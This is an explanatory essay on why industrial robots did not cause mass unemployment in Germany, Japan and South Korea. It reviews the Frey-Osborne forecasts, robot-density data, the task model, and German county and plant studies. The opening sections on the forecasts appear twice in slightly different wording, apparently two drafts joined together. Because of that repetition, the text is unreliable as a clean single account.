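# Why Germany, Japan and Korea Kept Their Jobs Through Robot Automation, and What That Implies for AI

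## What job losses were predicted, and what happened instead?

Industrial robots spread through car and electronics factories from the 1970s onward, and Germany, Japan and South Korea have long been among their heaviest users. People have expected robots to cause mass unemployment for about as long. This expectation grew stronger in the 2010s, when researchers began estimating what share of existing jobs computers and robots might be able to do and put it at close to half. Yet in all three countries, a larger share of working-age people had a job in 2024 than in 1994. Whether the forecasts were wrong depends on what they measured, which newspapers seldom reported correctly.

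### The forecasts

The best-known prediction came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by any computer-controlled equipment, including software and robots. They began with a workshop where they and a group of machine learning researchers hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not.

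For the rest they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation demands. They picked nine of its ratings, all for things that machines did badly at the time, such as handling objects in awkward spaces, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They then trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47% of American workers in 2010. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in those below 0.3.

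Frey and Osborne trained their classifier on half of their labels and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That decent score shows only that the labels followed the nine ratings in a regular way. It couldn't show that the labels were right, because nobody could yet observe which occupations machines would take over. The 47% estimate therefore depends on one group's judgement of 70 jobs.

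Researchers soon applied the method to other countries. The Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, worked with Frey and Osborne to study 601 occupations that employed 42.8 million people in Japan, and found that computers could replace 49% of these jobs within 10 to 20 years, the South China Morning Post reported. The economist Benjamin David estimated 55% for Japan in 2017 with a similar approach. For Germany, economists at the bank ING-DiBa estimated 59% in 2015, while Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 42% the same year. The LG Economic Research Institute estimated 43% for Korea in 2018. The seventeen-point gap between the German estimates suggests that the method becomes imprecise when researchers have to match American occupations to foreign ones.

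A more basic objection is that the method treats everyone with the same job title as doing the same work. Machines take over tasks, and a job disappears only if too few tasks are left. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used an international survey in which workers report what they do. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of the clerks surveyed worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Allowing for such differences lowered the estimated share of jobs at high risk to 9% in the United States, 12% in Germany, 7% in Japan and 6% in Korea.

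Dengler and Matthes (2018), in *The Impacts of Digital Transformation on the Labour Market*, made the same point for Germany using different data. They judged whether a computer or computer-controlled machine could do each task listed in the German employment agency's catalogue of occupations. When they assumed that whole occupations would vanish, 47% of German employees were at risk, the same share as in America. The share fell to 15% when they counted only people in occupations where machines could do more than 70% of the tasks.

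I would not read the low numbers as the true ones, however.

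## What job losses were predicted, and what happened instead?

Industrial robots spread through car and electronics factories from the 1970s onward, and Germany, Japan and South Korea have long been among their heaviest users. For about as long, people have feared that such machines would cause mass unemployment. The fear grew in the 2010s, when researchers estimated that computers and robots might be able to do close to half of existing jobs. Yet in all three countries, a larger share of working-age people had a job in 2024 than thirty years earlier. This does not necessarily make the estimates wrong, because they measured how many jobs machines might be able to do, though newspapers seldom reported them that way.

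### The forecasts

The best-known prediction came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013). *The Future of Employment* estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by any computer-controlled equipment, whether software or robots. Working with a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not.

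For the rest they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation demands. They picked nine of its ratings, all for things that machines did badly at the time, such as working in cramped spaces, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They then trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. They counted occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and 47% of American workers were in these occupations in 2010. Another 19% were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were in occupations below 0.3.

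When Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of their labels and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a decent result, but it only means that the labels followed the nine ratings in a regular way. Nobody could yet observe which occupations machines would take over, so the test couldn't show whether the labels were right, and the 47% estimate depends on one group's judgement of 70 jobs.

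Other researchers soon applied the method to other countries. The Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, worked with Frey and Osborne on 601 occupations that employed 42.8 million people in Japan, and estimated that computers could replace 49% of these jobs within 10 to 20 years, as the South China Morning Post reported. The economist Benjamin David used a similar approach in 2017 and got 55% for Japan. For Germany, economists at the bank ING-DiBa estimated 59% in 2015, while Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 42%, also in 2015. The LG Economic Research Institute estimated 43% for Korea in 2018. The 17-point gap between the two German estimates is a fair measure of how imprecise the method becomes when researchers have to match American occupations to foreign ones.

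A more basic objection is that the method assumes everyone with the same job title does the same work. Machines take over individual tasks within a job, and the job disappears only if too few are left. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used an international survey in which workers report what they do. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. When the paper accounted for such differences, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9% in the United States, 12% in Germany, 7% in Japan and 6% in Korea.

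Dengler and Matthes (2018), in *The Impacts of Digital Transformation on the Labour Market*, made the same point from different data. They judged whether a computer or computer-controlled machine could do each task listed in the German employment agency's catalogue of occupations. When they assumed that whole occupations would vanish, 47% of German employees were at risk, the same share as in America. The figure was 15% when they counted only people in occupations where machines could do more than 70% of the tasks.

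The low estimates may also be unreliable. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any errors in the original 70 labels carry over into their estimates. A task-based share also changes with the technology. When the Institute for Employment Research, where Dengler and Matthes worked, repeated the German study, the share rose from 15% for 2013 to 25% for 2016, 34% for 2019 and 38% for 2022, although more Germans had jobs in 2022 than in 2013.

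### What "at risk" meant

None of these studies forecast unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, any of which can delay a technology for decades. They also looked only at jobs that existed in 2010, so their analysis excluded new ones. Yumi Wakao, a researcher on the Nomura study, called its 49% figure "only a hypothetical technical calculation" in Vice's *Robots Could Take Over Nearly 50 Percent of Jobs in Japan*.

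The popular version of the Oxford result misread its 70% figure, which was a cut-off for sorting individual occupations into risk bands. Nobody had estimated the chance that all of those occupations would go. Yet Iwamoto and Tanoue's *Digitization, Computerization, Networking, Automation, and the Future of Jobs in Japan*, a paper from a Japanese government-linked institute, reports the result as a more than 70% risk that machines would replace 47% of the US working population within 10 to 20 years.

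Frey and Osborne were partly responsible for the popular reading of their forecast. They described their probability scale as a rough timeline, expected machines to replace the high-risk occupations "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and said truck driving would soon be automated. The United States had about 1.6 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2013 and about 2 million ten years later. They were therefore wrong about the timing for at least one large occupation, though their outer limit of two decades runs to 2033. High employment today refutes the popular reading but mostly doesn't refute the forecast itself, partly because they predicted so little about employment.

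The 47% figure covered cashiers, office clerks and drivers as well as factory workers. The record of factory robots in Germany, Japan and Korea therefore cannot confirm or refute it, but can test the older, simpler fear that a country that fills its factories with machines will run out of work for people.

### Counting the robots

*Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (Our World in Data, 2026) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled machine that moves in three or more directions and that engineers can reprogram without altering its physical parts and adapt to different jobs, such as welding, assembly or packaging. A press that stamps only one part does not count, and neither does software.

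The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Its standard measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gives the densities for 2023, and its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives those for 2024. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reports the 2025 figures from a newer edition, published in November 2026.

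| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

Only Singapore, with 873 robots per 10,000 employees in 2025 and a very small manufacturing workforce, comes between Korea and the other two.

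The apparent two-thirds drop in China's robot density in 2024 came from a change in the number of workers used in the calculation, not from a loss of robots. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post that preceded the revision, ameliakmichael divided IFR's count of 1.76 million Chinese robots in 2023 by its density of 470 per 10,000 workers and got a workforce of about 37 million. That is close to the Chinese statistical yearbook's figure for "urban non-private units", which omits private and rural firms. China's census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Using the 105 million employees gives a 2023 density of 167.

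IFR says only that it now uses updated labour market data from China's statistics bureau, so the account of the old error is the blogger's inference, made without access to IFR's full report. The arithmetic supports it. But 167 and IFR's new 166 match partly by luck, because the 166 is for 2024, when China had about 2 million robots. Two million robots at a density of 166 imply some 120 million workers, which suggests that IFR now includes the self-employed. The correction also lowered the world average, which is why IFR could report a "record" of 162 for 2023 and another record of 152 for 2025.

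Korea's drop from 1,220 to 1,066 looks like a similar case. To cause a fall of an eighth in one year, Korean factories would have had to retire robots in bulk or hire a great many people. Neither fits, since Korean firms installed 30,000 robots in 2025 and had installed around 31,000 a year since 2019, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Purchases are just as unlikely to explain the jump of a fifth from 2023 to 2024. Most likely IFR's count of Korean workers changed, and the 1,220 that many articles still quote is the outlier. Korea leads by a wide margin on any of the three figures.

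Robot density is the number of robots divided by the number of employees, so a country that loses factory workers becomes more "robot-dense" even if it buys no robots. If a country has 400 robots and 10,000 workers, and a tenth of the workers leave, density rises from 400 to 444 robots per 10,000 workers. Germany's density rose in 2025 although its purchases of new robots fell by 8%. Because high density can be partly a result of job losses, researchers estimating the effect of robots on employment usually divide by the workforce of an earlier year.

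### Employment since 1994

The figures below start in 1994, when the German data that most researchers use begin. They are approximate and come from OECD series and national labour statistics. The employment rate is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have a job.

| | Employment rate, 1994 | 2013 | 2024 | Unemployment rate, 1994 | 2024 | Manufacturing's share of employment, 1994 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
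| Germany | 65% | 74% | 77% | 8.4% | 3.4% | 22% | 16% |
| Japan | 69% | 72% | 80% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 23% | 15% |
| South Korea | 63% | 65% | 70% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 24% | 16% |
| United States | 72% | 67% | 72% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 15% | 8% |

Total employment did not collapse, either over the thirty years or in the decade after the Oxford forecast. Comparing only the first and last years hides periods of high unemployment, though. German unemployment reached about 11% in 2005, and Korea's reached 7% in 1998 after the Asian financial crisis, but few economists blame robots for either peak. The employment rate also counts someone with a small part-time job the same as a full-time worker, and much of the rise in Germany and Japan came from women and older people taking up work, often part-time. The rise therefore shows only that the economy as a whole made up for whatever jobs robots destroyed, not that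 robots created jobs.

Factory jobs did not collapse in the three countries, but manufacturing's share of employment fell by roughly a third in Japan and Korea and by somewhat less in Germany. Japanese factories employed about 15 million people in 1994 and about 10.5 million in 2024. In Korea the number of factory jobs fell only slightly, from about 4.7 million to 4.4 million, while total employment grew by almost half, so most of the fall in the share came from job growth in other sectors. Germany lies between the two, and its factories have been cutting jobs again in recent years. America has fewer robots per worker than any of them but lost a larger proportion of its manufacturing share, which suggests that the decline is not a simple effect of robots. Trade, changing tastes and ordinary productivity growth also shrink factory employment.

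National totals can't separate these causes, because nobody can observe a Germany that went without robots. Frey and Osborne described the ideal experiment as two identical economies closed to trade, only one of which gets the new technology. The nearest practical substitute is a local labour market study, which compares regions within one country. Researchers measure each region's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries before the robots came with how fast robots then spread in each industry. A district full of car plants has high exposure, and a district of hotels has almost none. If employment then grows more slowly in the car district, and other differences between the two don't account for it, the gap is an estimate of the robots' effect on employment there. This estimate is relative, so it misses anything robots did to the whole country at once, such as making its cars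 cheaper. Exposure also measures only the potential for robot use, which may differ from the number of robots that local plants installed.

Some people can lose out even in a region that loses no jobs overall. A plant that brings in welding robots can keep all its welders but stop hiring apprentices. Its incumbents, the workers already employed when the robots arrive, keep their jobs, so the loss doesn't appear in dismissal statistics. The people who lose out are entrants, the mostly young people who would have started work there later and will have to look for jobs elsewhere.

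## How can machines replace workers without reducing employment?

When a robot takes over the welding in a car plant, the plant needs fewer welders for each car. Total employment need not fall, because cheaper cars may sell in larger numbers, the robots may create other work in the plant, and people may find jobs in other industries. Economists usually analyse these possibilities with Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, which builds on work from the 1990s. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the model to interpret changes in US employment, and *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out a fuller version with many industries and kinds of worker.

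### Tasks and the frontier

Making a product such as a smartphone takes many tasks, including design, making the chip and the battery, assembly, quality control and marketing. In the task model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task. Different tasks are poor substitutes for one another, since extra assembly can't make up for a missing battery.

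*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) arranges an industry's tasks along a line from 0 to 1, starting with those where robots have the greatest advantage over people. Robots can't do the tasks beyond a certain point on the line, called the frontier, at any price. The paper assumes that robots are cheaper than workers for every task up to the frontier, so firms use them for all of those tasks. Automation in this model means that the frontier moves further along the line and robots take over more tasks from workers.

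Firms still use people for many tasks that robots could do, because installing robots is expensive. *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023), a study of German factories, includes a one-off adoption cost in its model. In the model, only large, productive firms buy robots, because they make enough units to recover that cost.

Automation means that machines take over tasks workers used to do. A fall in the price of painting robots doesn't count as automation in an industry that already paints with robots, because the firm saves money but no worker loses a task. If engineers build a robot that can fit windscreens, however, the workers who fitted them lose that task, which reduces the demand for those workers. This is called the displacement effect. The robot also cuts costs, and the resulting extra output raises the demand for workers in the remaining tasks,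 which is called the productivity effect.

Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which is called the reinstatement effect. Deng and colleagues give operating, programming and maintaining robots as examples. Sometimes a new task grows into an occupation, as radiology did after the invention of X-ray imaging. Finally, employment can move from the automating industry to others, which is called reallocation.

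### Employment in one industry

Adachi and his co-authors combine displacement and productivity effects in one equation for an industry's employment:

change in employment = task shift + (σ − ε) × change in output price + common term

In symbols, this is d ln L = d ln A + (σ − ε) × d ln P + a, where "d ln" means a small proportional change, L is employment and P is the price of the industry's product. A measures the tasks left to workers, so it falls when the frontier moves.

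σ (sigma) measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms use σ% less of it relative to the other. ε (epsilon) measures how strongly demand responds to price. A 1% price cut raises sales by ε%.

The common term, a, covers wages, the general price level and total income, which are the same for every industry in a given year. If robots make the whole country richer, the gain appears in a, so comparisons between industries or between regions don't capture it.

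Suppose, as an invented example, that robots take over 10% of the work that people did in an industry, that the price of its product falls by 8% as a result, and that σ is 0.5. Firms will cut labour by a further 4% (0.5 × 8%) for each unit they make, because the workers' tasks are now dear compared with the robots'. Without extra sales, employment would fall by 14%. The outcome depends on the buyers:

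- If ε is 2, sales rise by 16% and employment rises by about 2%: −10% + (0.5 − 2) × (−8%) = +2%.
- If ε is 0.6, sales rise by only 4.8% and employment falls by about 9%: −10% + (0.5 − 0.6) × (−8%) = −9.2%.

The robots and the saving are the same in both cases. Employment breaks even at an ε of 1.75. If ε is no larger than σ, a lower price cannot raise employment, because firms cut the labour used per unit at least as fast as sales grow. Deng and colleagues prove that a single firm's employment must likewise fall if its tasks substitute for one another at least as easily as demand responds to price, and may rise or fall otherwise.

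This calculation assumes that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to buyers. If they kept half of it as profit, the price would fall by only 4% and sales would rise by 8% with an ε of 2. Employment would then fall by 6% instead of rising by 2%.

The equation also leaves out new tasks, because Adachi and his co-authors assume a fixed range of tasks. Adding new tasks, or reinstatement, would make the task shift in the example smaller. If the robots create new work equal to 4% of what people did before, the net shift is −6%, and employment falls by about 5% instead of 9% when demand is weak.

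### So-so automation

An 8% price cut from automating a tenth of the work is a generous assumption. If every task cost the same when workers did it, the robots would have to do their tenth for about a third of what the workers cost. Firms will also buy machines that save much less, since even a machine slightly cheaper than a worker lowers their costs. If the robots cost 90% as much as the workers, the price falls by only about 1%, and employment falls by about 8.5% even with an ε of 2.

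Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. These machines displace as many people as excellent ones would but lower costs so little that they have hardly any productivity effect. Acemoglu's examples in Robohub's *study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* are automated telephone menus and supermarket self-checkouts, where customers do the work instead of paid staff. The saving can also be small because the workers were already good at the task. A mediocre robot can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one that does the same tasks.

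Automation may hurt workers by lowering their pay instead of reducing employment. In the main model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of people who want to work is fixed and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so automation can't cause unemployment. In the simplest version of the model, the change in a group's wage is (1/σ) × (growth in total output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines). If a group loses 10% of its tasks, output grows by 1% and σ is 0.5, the group's wage falls by 18%.

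That is an extreme case, because these workers cannot move to other tasks. When workers can move, they compete with other groups, which spreads the loss. Average wages still rise in the model in proportion to the cost savings, but this depends on competitive markets and plentiful capital. Automation lowers the labour share, the part of income paid to workers, in any case.

Acemoglu and colleagues also measured these effects between 1980 and 2016 for 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born abroad. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, wages fell 12% relative to other groups and hours worked per person fell 8.2%. In a group that gained 10% in new tasks, relative wages rose 8.5% and hours worked rose 26%. These comparisons cannot capture gains that all groups shared, but they suggest that both pay and hours fall when workers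 lose tasks. Wages in Germany, Japan and Korea therefore deserve as much attention as job counts.

### When employment holds up

Employment is most likely to survive automation where buyers respond strongly to lower prices, enough tasks remain for people, and other industries are hiring.

Demand can be very responsive in a young industry and hardly respond at all in an old one. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated ε for three American industries at dates roughly a century or more apart:

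| | Early estimate of ε | Late estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He explains that most people could at first afford cloth only for essential clothing, so each price cut opened up new uses, such as curtains. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more workers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, lower prices no longer opened up new uses in this way. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the later losses.

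Bessen calls the estimates "very rough". The curve he fitted also makes demand less responsive as prices fall, so the direction of the change partly reflects his choice of curve. Still, employment in all three industries rose for decades and then fell, while productivity grew throughout.

The ε of 0.15 for cars describes how Americans' total car purchases respond to price. Demand for a single manufacturer's cars is much more responsive, because a price cut also wins customers from rivals. Deng and colleagues accordingly assume an ε above 1 for each firm. A country that exports much of its output is in a similar position, so the low figure is less worrying for exporters that put many of their robots into car plants. But some of the added sales come at the expense of other firms. Deng and colleagues cite research finding that French firms that adopted robots grew while their competitors shrank.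 Employment growth in plants with robots is therefore weak evidence about employment in the industry as a whole.

Responsive demand creates jobs only if production still needs workers, so the number of tasks left to people matters. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. In many other occupations, machines had taken over some of the tasks and people still did the rest.

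The same advance in technology also hurts workers more when they have few tasks left. If people do all 100 of an industry's equally large tasks and robots take five, workers lose 5% of their work. If people do only ten and robots take five, they lose half. Even with an ε of 2, the price would have to fall by about a third to make up for that loss. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid the extreme case by assuming that every group of workers has some tasks that neither machines nor other groups can do. This assumption suits factory robots well but is much less safe for AI that could do most cognitive work.

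Other industries matter most when demand for the product responds little to price. In the invented example with an ε of 0.6, buyers pay 8% less per unit and buy 4.8% more, so they spend about 3% less on the product. They can spend the savings in other industries, such as restaurants or health care, which may then hire. With an ε of 2, buyers spend about 9% more on the product, and some of this money would otherwise have gone to other industries. An automating industry that adds jobs may therefore be drawing them from other industries.

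Economists disagree about which case is more typical. For the United States, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that firms substitute between tasks more readily than buyers respond to price, so lower prices push workers out of the automating industries. In Japan, Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots raised employment in the industries that used them. Germany looks more like what Acemoglu and colleagues assume. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that robots reduced manufacturing employment there but that new service jobs fully offset the losses.

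A welder who loses a job may not be the one who gets the new job, and the new job may need a qualification the welder doesn't have. New workers who have not yet chosen a trade can move into the new jobs more easily, though those jobs may pay less than the car plant would have.

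## What happened to German workers when robots arrived?

German social security records show where almost everyone in the private sector worked each year, in which occupation and for what pay. They exclude civil servants and the self-employed. Dauth and colleagues used these records to follow workers from 1994 to 2014. They found that new service jobs offset the factory losses, and that the people harmed were mainly those who had not yet started work when the robots arrived. Their evidence that plants kept existing workers is stronger than their evidence that service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs.

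### Comparing 402 counties

The IFR counts robots only by country and industry, so Dauth and colleagues used each county's mix of 25 industries in 1994 to estimate how many robots it gained. Car makers added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers over the twenty years, so the estimate for a county with a tenth of its workers in car plants is at least 10 robots per 1,000 workers. The average county gained an estimated 4.6, and the middle half of counties gained between 1.4 and 4.5. Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have large plants, gained the most.

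The comparison of employment growth between counties adjusted for the make-up of the local workforce, the mix of broad industries, trade with China and Eastern Europe, and investment in computers.

A simple comparison could still mislead, because rising world demand for German cars may lead car makers to buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide any jobs the robots destroyed. Dauth and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a substitute measure that should be free of this problem. They predicted German robot growth from robot growth in the same industries in Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the UK. Better welding robots raise purchases in all of these countries, but a boom in orders for Volkswagen does not make French factories automate. The instrument would fail if car makers all over Europe boomed together. Using it hardly changed the result. Each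 additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced manufacturing employment by an estimated 0.44% without the instrument and 0.47% with it.

### Factory jobs lost and service jobs gained

Employment outside manufacturing rose by 0.72% for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, and total employment by a negligible 0.07%. Dauth and colleagues also converted their results into jobs per robot. The average county had about 280 jobs in the social security records per 1,000 inhabitants, so one more robot per 1,000 workers meant 0.28 of a robot per 1,000 inhabitants. That increase left 0.48 fewer manufacturing jobs per 1,000 inhabitants than there would otherwise have been, and dividing 0.48 by 0.28 gives 1.7 jobs lost per robot. The same calculation gives 2.0 more jobs per robot outside manufacturing, and a net gain of 0.3.

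The loss of manufacturing jobs from robots was modest compared with the overall decline in German manufacturing employment. Over twenty years, a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure lost about 1.4% more of its manufacturing employment than a county at the 25th percentile. Manufacturing employment in the average county fell by almost 10% in the same period. The losses were in routine jobs, at about 2.3 per robot, while the estimate for non-routine factory jobs is a small gain that could easily be zero.

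Nearly nine tenths of the gain outside manufacturing came from firms that serve other businesses, such as IT providers, cleaners and security companies. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained almost nothing. So the local gain came from company spending rather than from shoppers saving money on cheaper goods. This makes sense, because people who buy a cheaper Volkswagen live all over the world and spend the money they save where they live.

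Some of these service jobs may not be new. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaning jobs are counted in business services instead of manufacturing, though no robot took over any cleaning. German firms did outsource more in these years, and Dauth and colleagues accept that automation may have sped this up. The data can't distinguish relabelled jobs from new ones.

The offset also depended on the car industry. Dauth and colleagues separated car-industry robots from all others and found that both were associated with similar losses of manufacturing jobs. Each additional car-industry robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a 0.71% gain in service employment, compared with 0.07% for robots in other industries. Counties that automated plastics or metal production therefore showed little sign of an offset, although the estimate for them is imprecise.

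### Who adjusted

Because the records track individuals, Dauth and colleagues could split the manufacturing loss by where each 2014 factory worker had been in 1994. The figures below are percentage points of 1994 manufacturing employment for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

| Position of the worker in 1994 | Effect on manufacturing employment in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Same plant as in 2014 | +0.17 |
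| Another manufacturing plant in the county | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
| A job outside manufacturing in the county | −0.05 |
| A job in another county | 0.00 |
| Not working | −0.09 |
| Total | −0.47 |

Incumbent workers were more likely to stay at their original plant and less likely to move to another manufacturer. Together, these two effects amount to a loss of only 0.08 points. Entrants account for 0.25 points, over half of the total.

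German plants shrank mostly by hiring fewer people, and robots did not cause mass layoffs. As a result, few workers moved from factories to services, even though jobs did. More often, someone who would have started at a car plant started at an IT or security firm instead. People entering the labor market accounted for almost four fifths of the job gains outside manufacturing.

It is hard to say how much young people lost by taking service jobs instead of factory jobs. Those in exposed counties went to university more often, took fewer apprenticeships and did less routine work. Dauth and colleagues think they may even have gained in the long run. But the study's individual earnings data cover only people who already worked in factories in 1994, so we can't tell whether a young person at a security firm earned less than a car plant would have paid.

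Among workers already employed when robots arrived, three quarters of the extra retention came from people who stayed at their plant but changed occupation, as measured across 54 occupational fields. Their new occupations tended to pay more and involve fewer routine tasks. The extra retention was about twice as large in regions with more union members.

Dauth and colleagues followed 720,562 people who were between 22 and 44 in 1994 and had been with their manufacturing employer for at least two years. They compared workers in an industry that added 26 robots per 1,000 workers, the upper quartile, with workers in one that added 5.5, the lower quartile. Over the next twenty years, the more exposed workers spent 171 more days at their original plant and about 141 fewer days with other employers. In total, they were employed for about a month longer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

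Earnings followed the same pattern. Over two decades, the more exposed workers earned more at their original plant, by 43% of a year's starting pay, and less from all other employers, by 52%. The net loss of about 9%, or roughly 3,400 euros, could also be due to chance. Dauth and colleagues infer that robots benefited workers who stayed, while those who had to leave lost pay and did not easily recover.

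I would put less weight on the second half of that claim, because the 52% combines lower pay after leaving with less time at other employers. At the sample's average daily earnings, 141 days are worth about 46% of a year's pay, so most of the shortfall comes from exposed workers spending fewer days there. People who lose a long-held job usually lose earnings, and these workers probably did too, but we can't tell from the totals how much.

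The effect on pay also differed by occupation. Over the twenty years, machine operators in the more exposed industry lost a total of about 41% of one year's pay compared with operators in the less exposed one. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and chemists lost nothing and may have gained a little.

### How certain the job numbers are

Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt are hundreds of kilometres apart, but both depend on the car industry, so a shock to that industry, such as a change in fuel prices, affects both. They are therefore not independent pieces of evidence about robots. Standard errors measure how far chance could have moved an estimate, and conventional ones allow for links between neighbouring counties but not between distant counties with similar industries. Dauth and colleagues also report stricter standard errors that allow for these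 distant links, using a method by Adão, Kolesár and Morales.

An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is about twice its standard error. With conventional errors, the percentage loss in manufacturing is 2.9 times its error and the gain outside manufacturing 2.2 times. With the stricter errors both ratios fall to 1.6, so neither result is significant. Converted into jobs per robot, the stricter errors imply roughly these ranges:

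| | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −3.8 to +0.4 |
| Outside manufacturing | +2.0 | −1.1 to +5.1 |
| All jobs | +0.3 | −1.9 to +2.5 |

Dauth and colleagues describe the manufacturing losses as "fully offset". Their best estimate supports this, but the data are also consistent with a net loss of nearly two jobs per robot or a net gain of more than two.

The evidence that incumbents stayed at their plants is stronger. The county comparison remains significant with the stricter standard errors, and the estimate from the individual data is 4.5 times its standard error. The loss for entrants is less certain, at 1.8 times its stricter standard error.

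Dauth and colleagues also checked whether robots had gone to counties where factories were already in decline, using data on western Germany from 1984 to 1994, before the robots they study arrived. Manufacturing had, if anything, grown faster in the counties that would later have high exposure, so the later loss was not the continuation of an old decline. Employment outside manufacturing had also grown faster in these counties, so part of the later service gain may be an older trend. When they adjusted for growth in the earlier decade, the service gain in western Germany fell from 0.68% to 0.54%, while the manufacturing loss hardly changed.

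The choice of years matters more. If the comparison stops in 2007, before the financial crisis, the manufacturing loss shrinks from 0.47% to 0.13% for each additional robot per 1,000 workers and is far from statistically significant. The service gain also shrinks, to 0.40%. Either robots reduced factory employment mostly after 2007, or something else hurt the exposed counties in those years, and I don't think the study can show which.

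### From counties to the whole country

Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that comparing counties is a poor way to measure national effects, because it misses any effect robots had on all counties at once. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs, and that robots accounted for about 275,000 lost jobs, almost 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014. That figure is only right if robots had no effect on factories in counties with no exposure. A car plant that automates may win orders from a rival in another German county, which would make the true national loss larger. If it wins them from a plant in France instead, the German loss would be smaller.

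More than a quarter of the job gain outside manufacturing came from people who had worked in another county in 1994. They added to employment in the exposed county, but many may only have moved from jobs elsewhere in Germany. The gain could therefore offset less of the manufacturing job loss nationally than locally, unless the counties they left filled the vacancies with people who would otherwise have been out of work.

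### Inside the plants that bought robots

*Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) used a 2019 survey of over 15,000 plants and found that only 1.55% of German plants used robots in 2018. Even in manufacturing the share was only 8.2%, and about three quarters of plants in the car and plastics industries had no robots. But the manufacturing plants that used robots were large and employed about 30% of manufacturing workers. The top 5% of robot users owned more than half of all the robots.

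The county study calculates exposure from each county's mix of industries, so a county full of small parts makers may count as highly exposed even if it has no robots. The county estimates also combine plants that bought robots with plants that competed against them.

Deng and colleagues compared 116 manufacturing plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with 1,962 plants that never had any, from three years before the purchase to one year after. Employment at the plants that bought robots rose by about 5% relative to the others in the year the robots arrived, and was still about 5% higher a year later. Hiring rose by about 24% in the first year.

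Young workers gained the most. The number of employees aged 20 to 34 rose by 11% relative to the other plants, and by 13% a year later. Employment of people aged 55 to 65 did not change. Among occupations, employment grew most for engineers, technicians and managers, by 7% to 10%.

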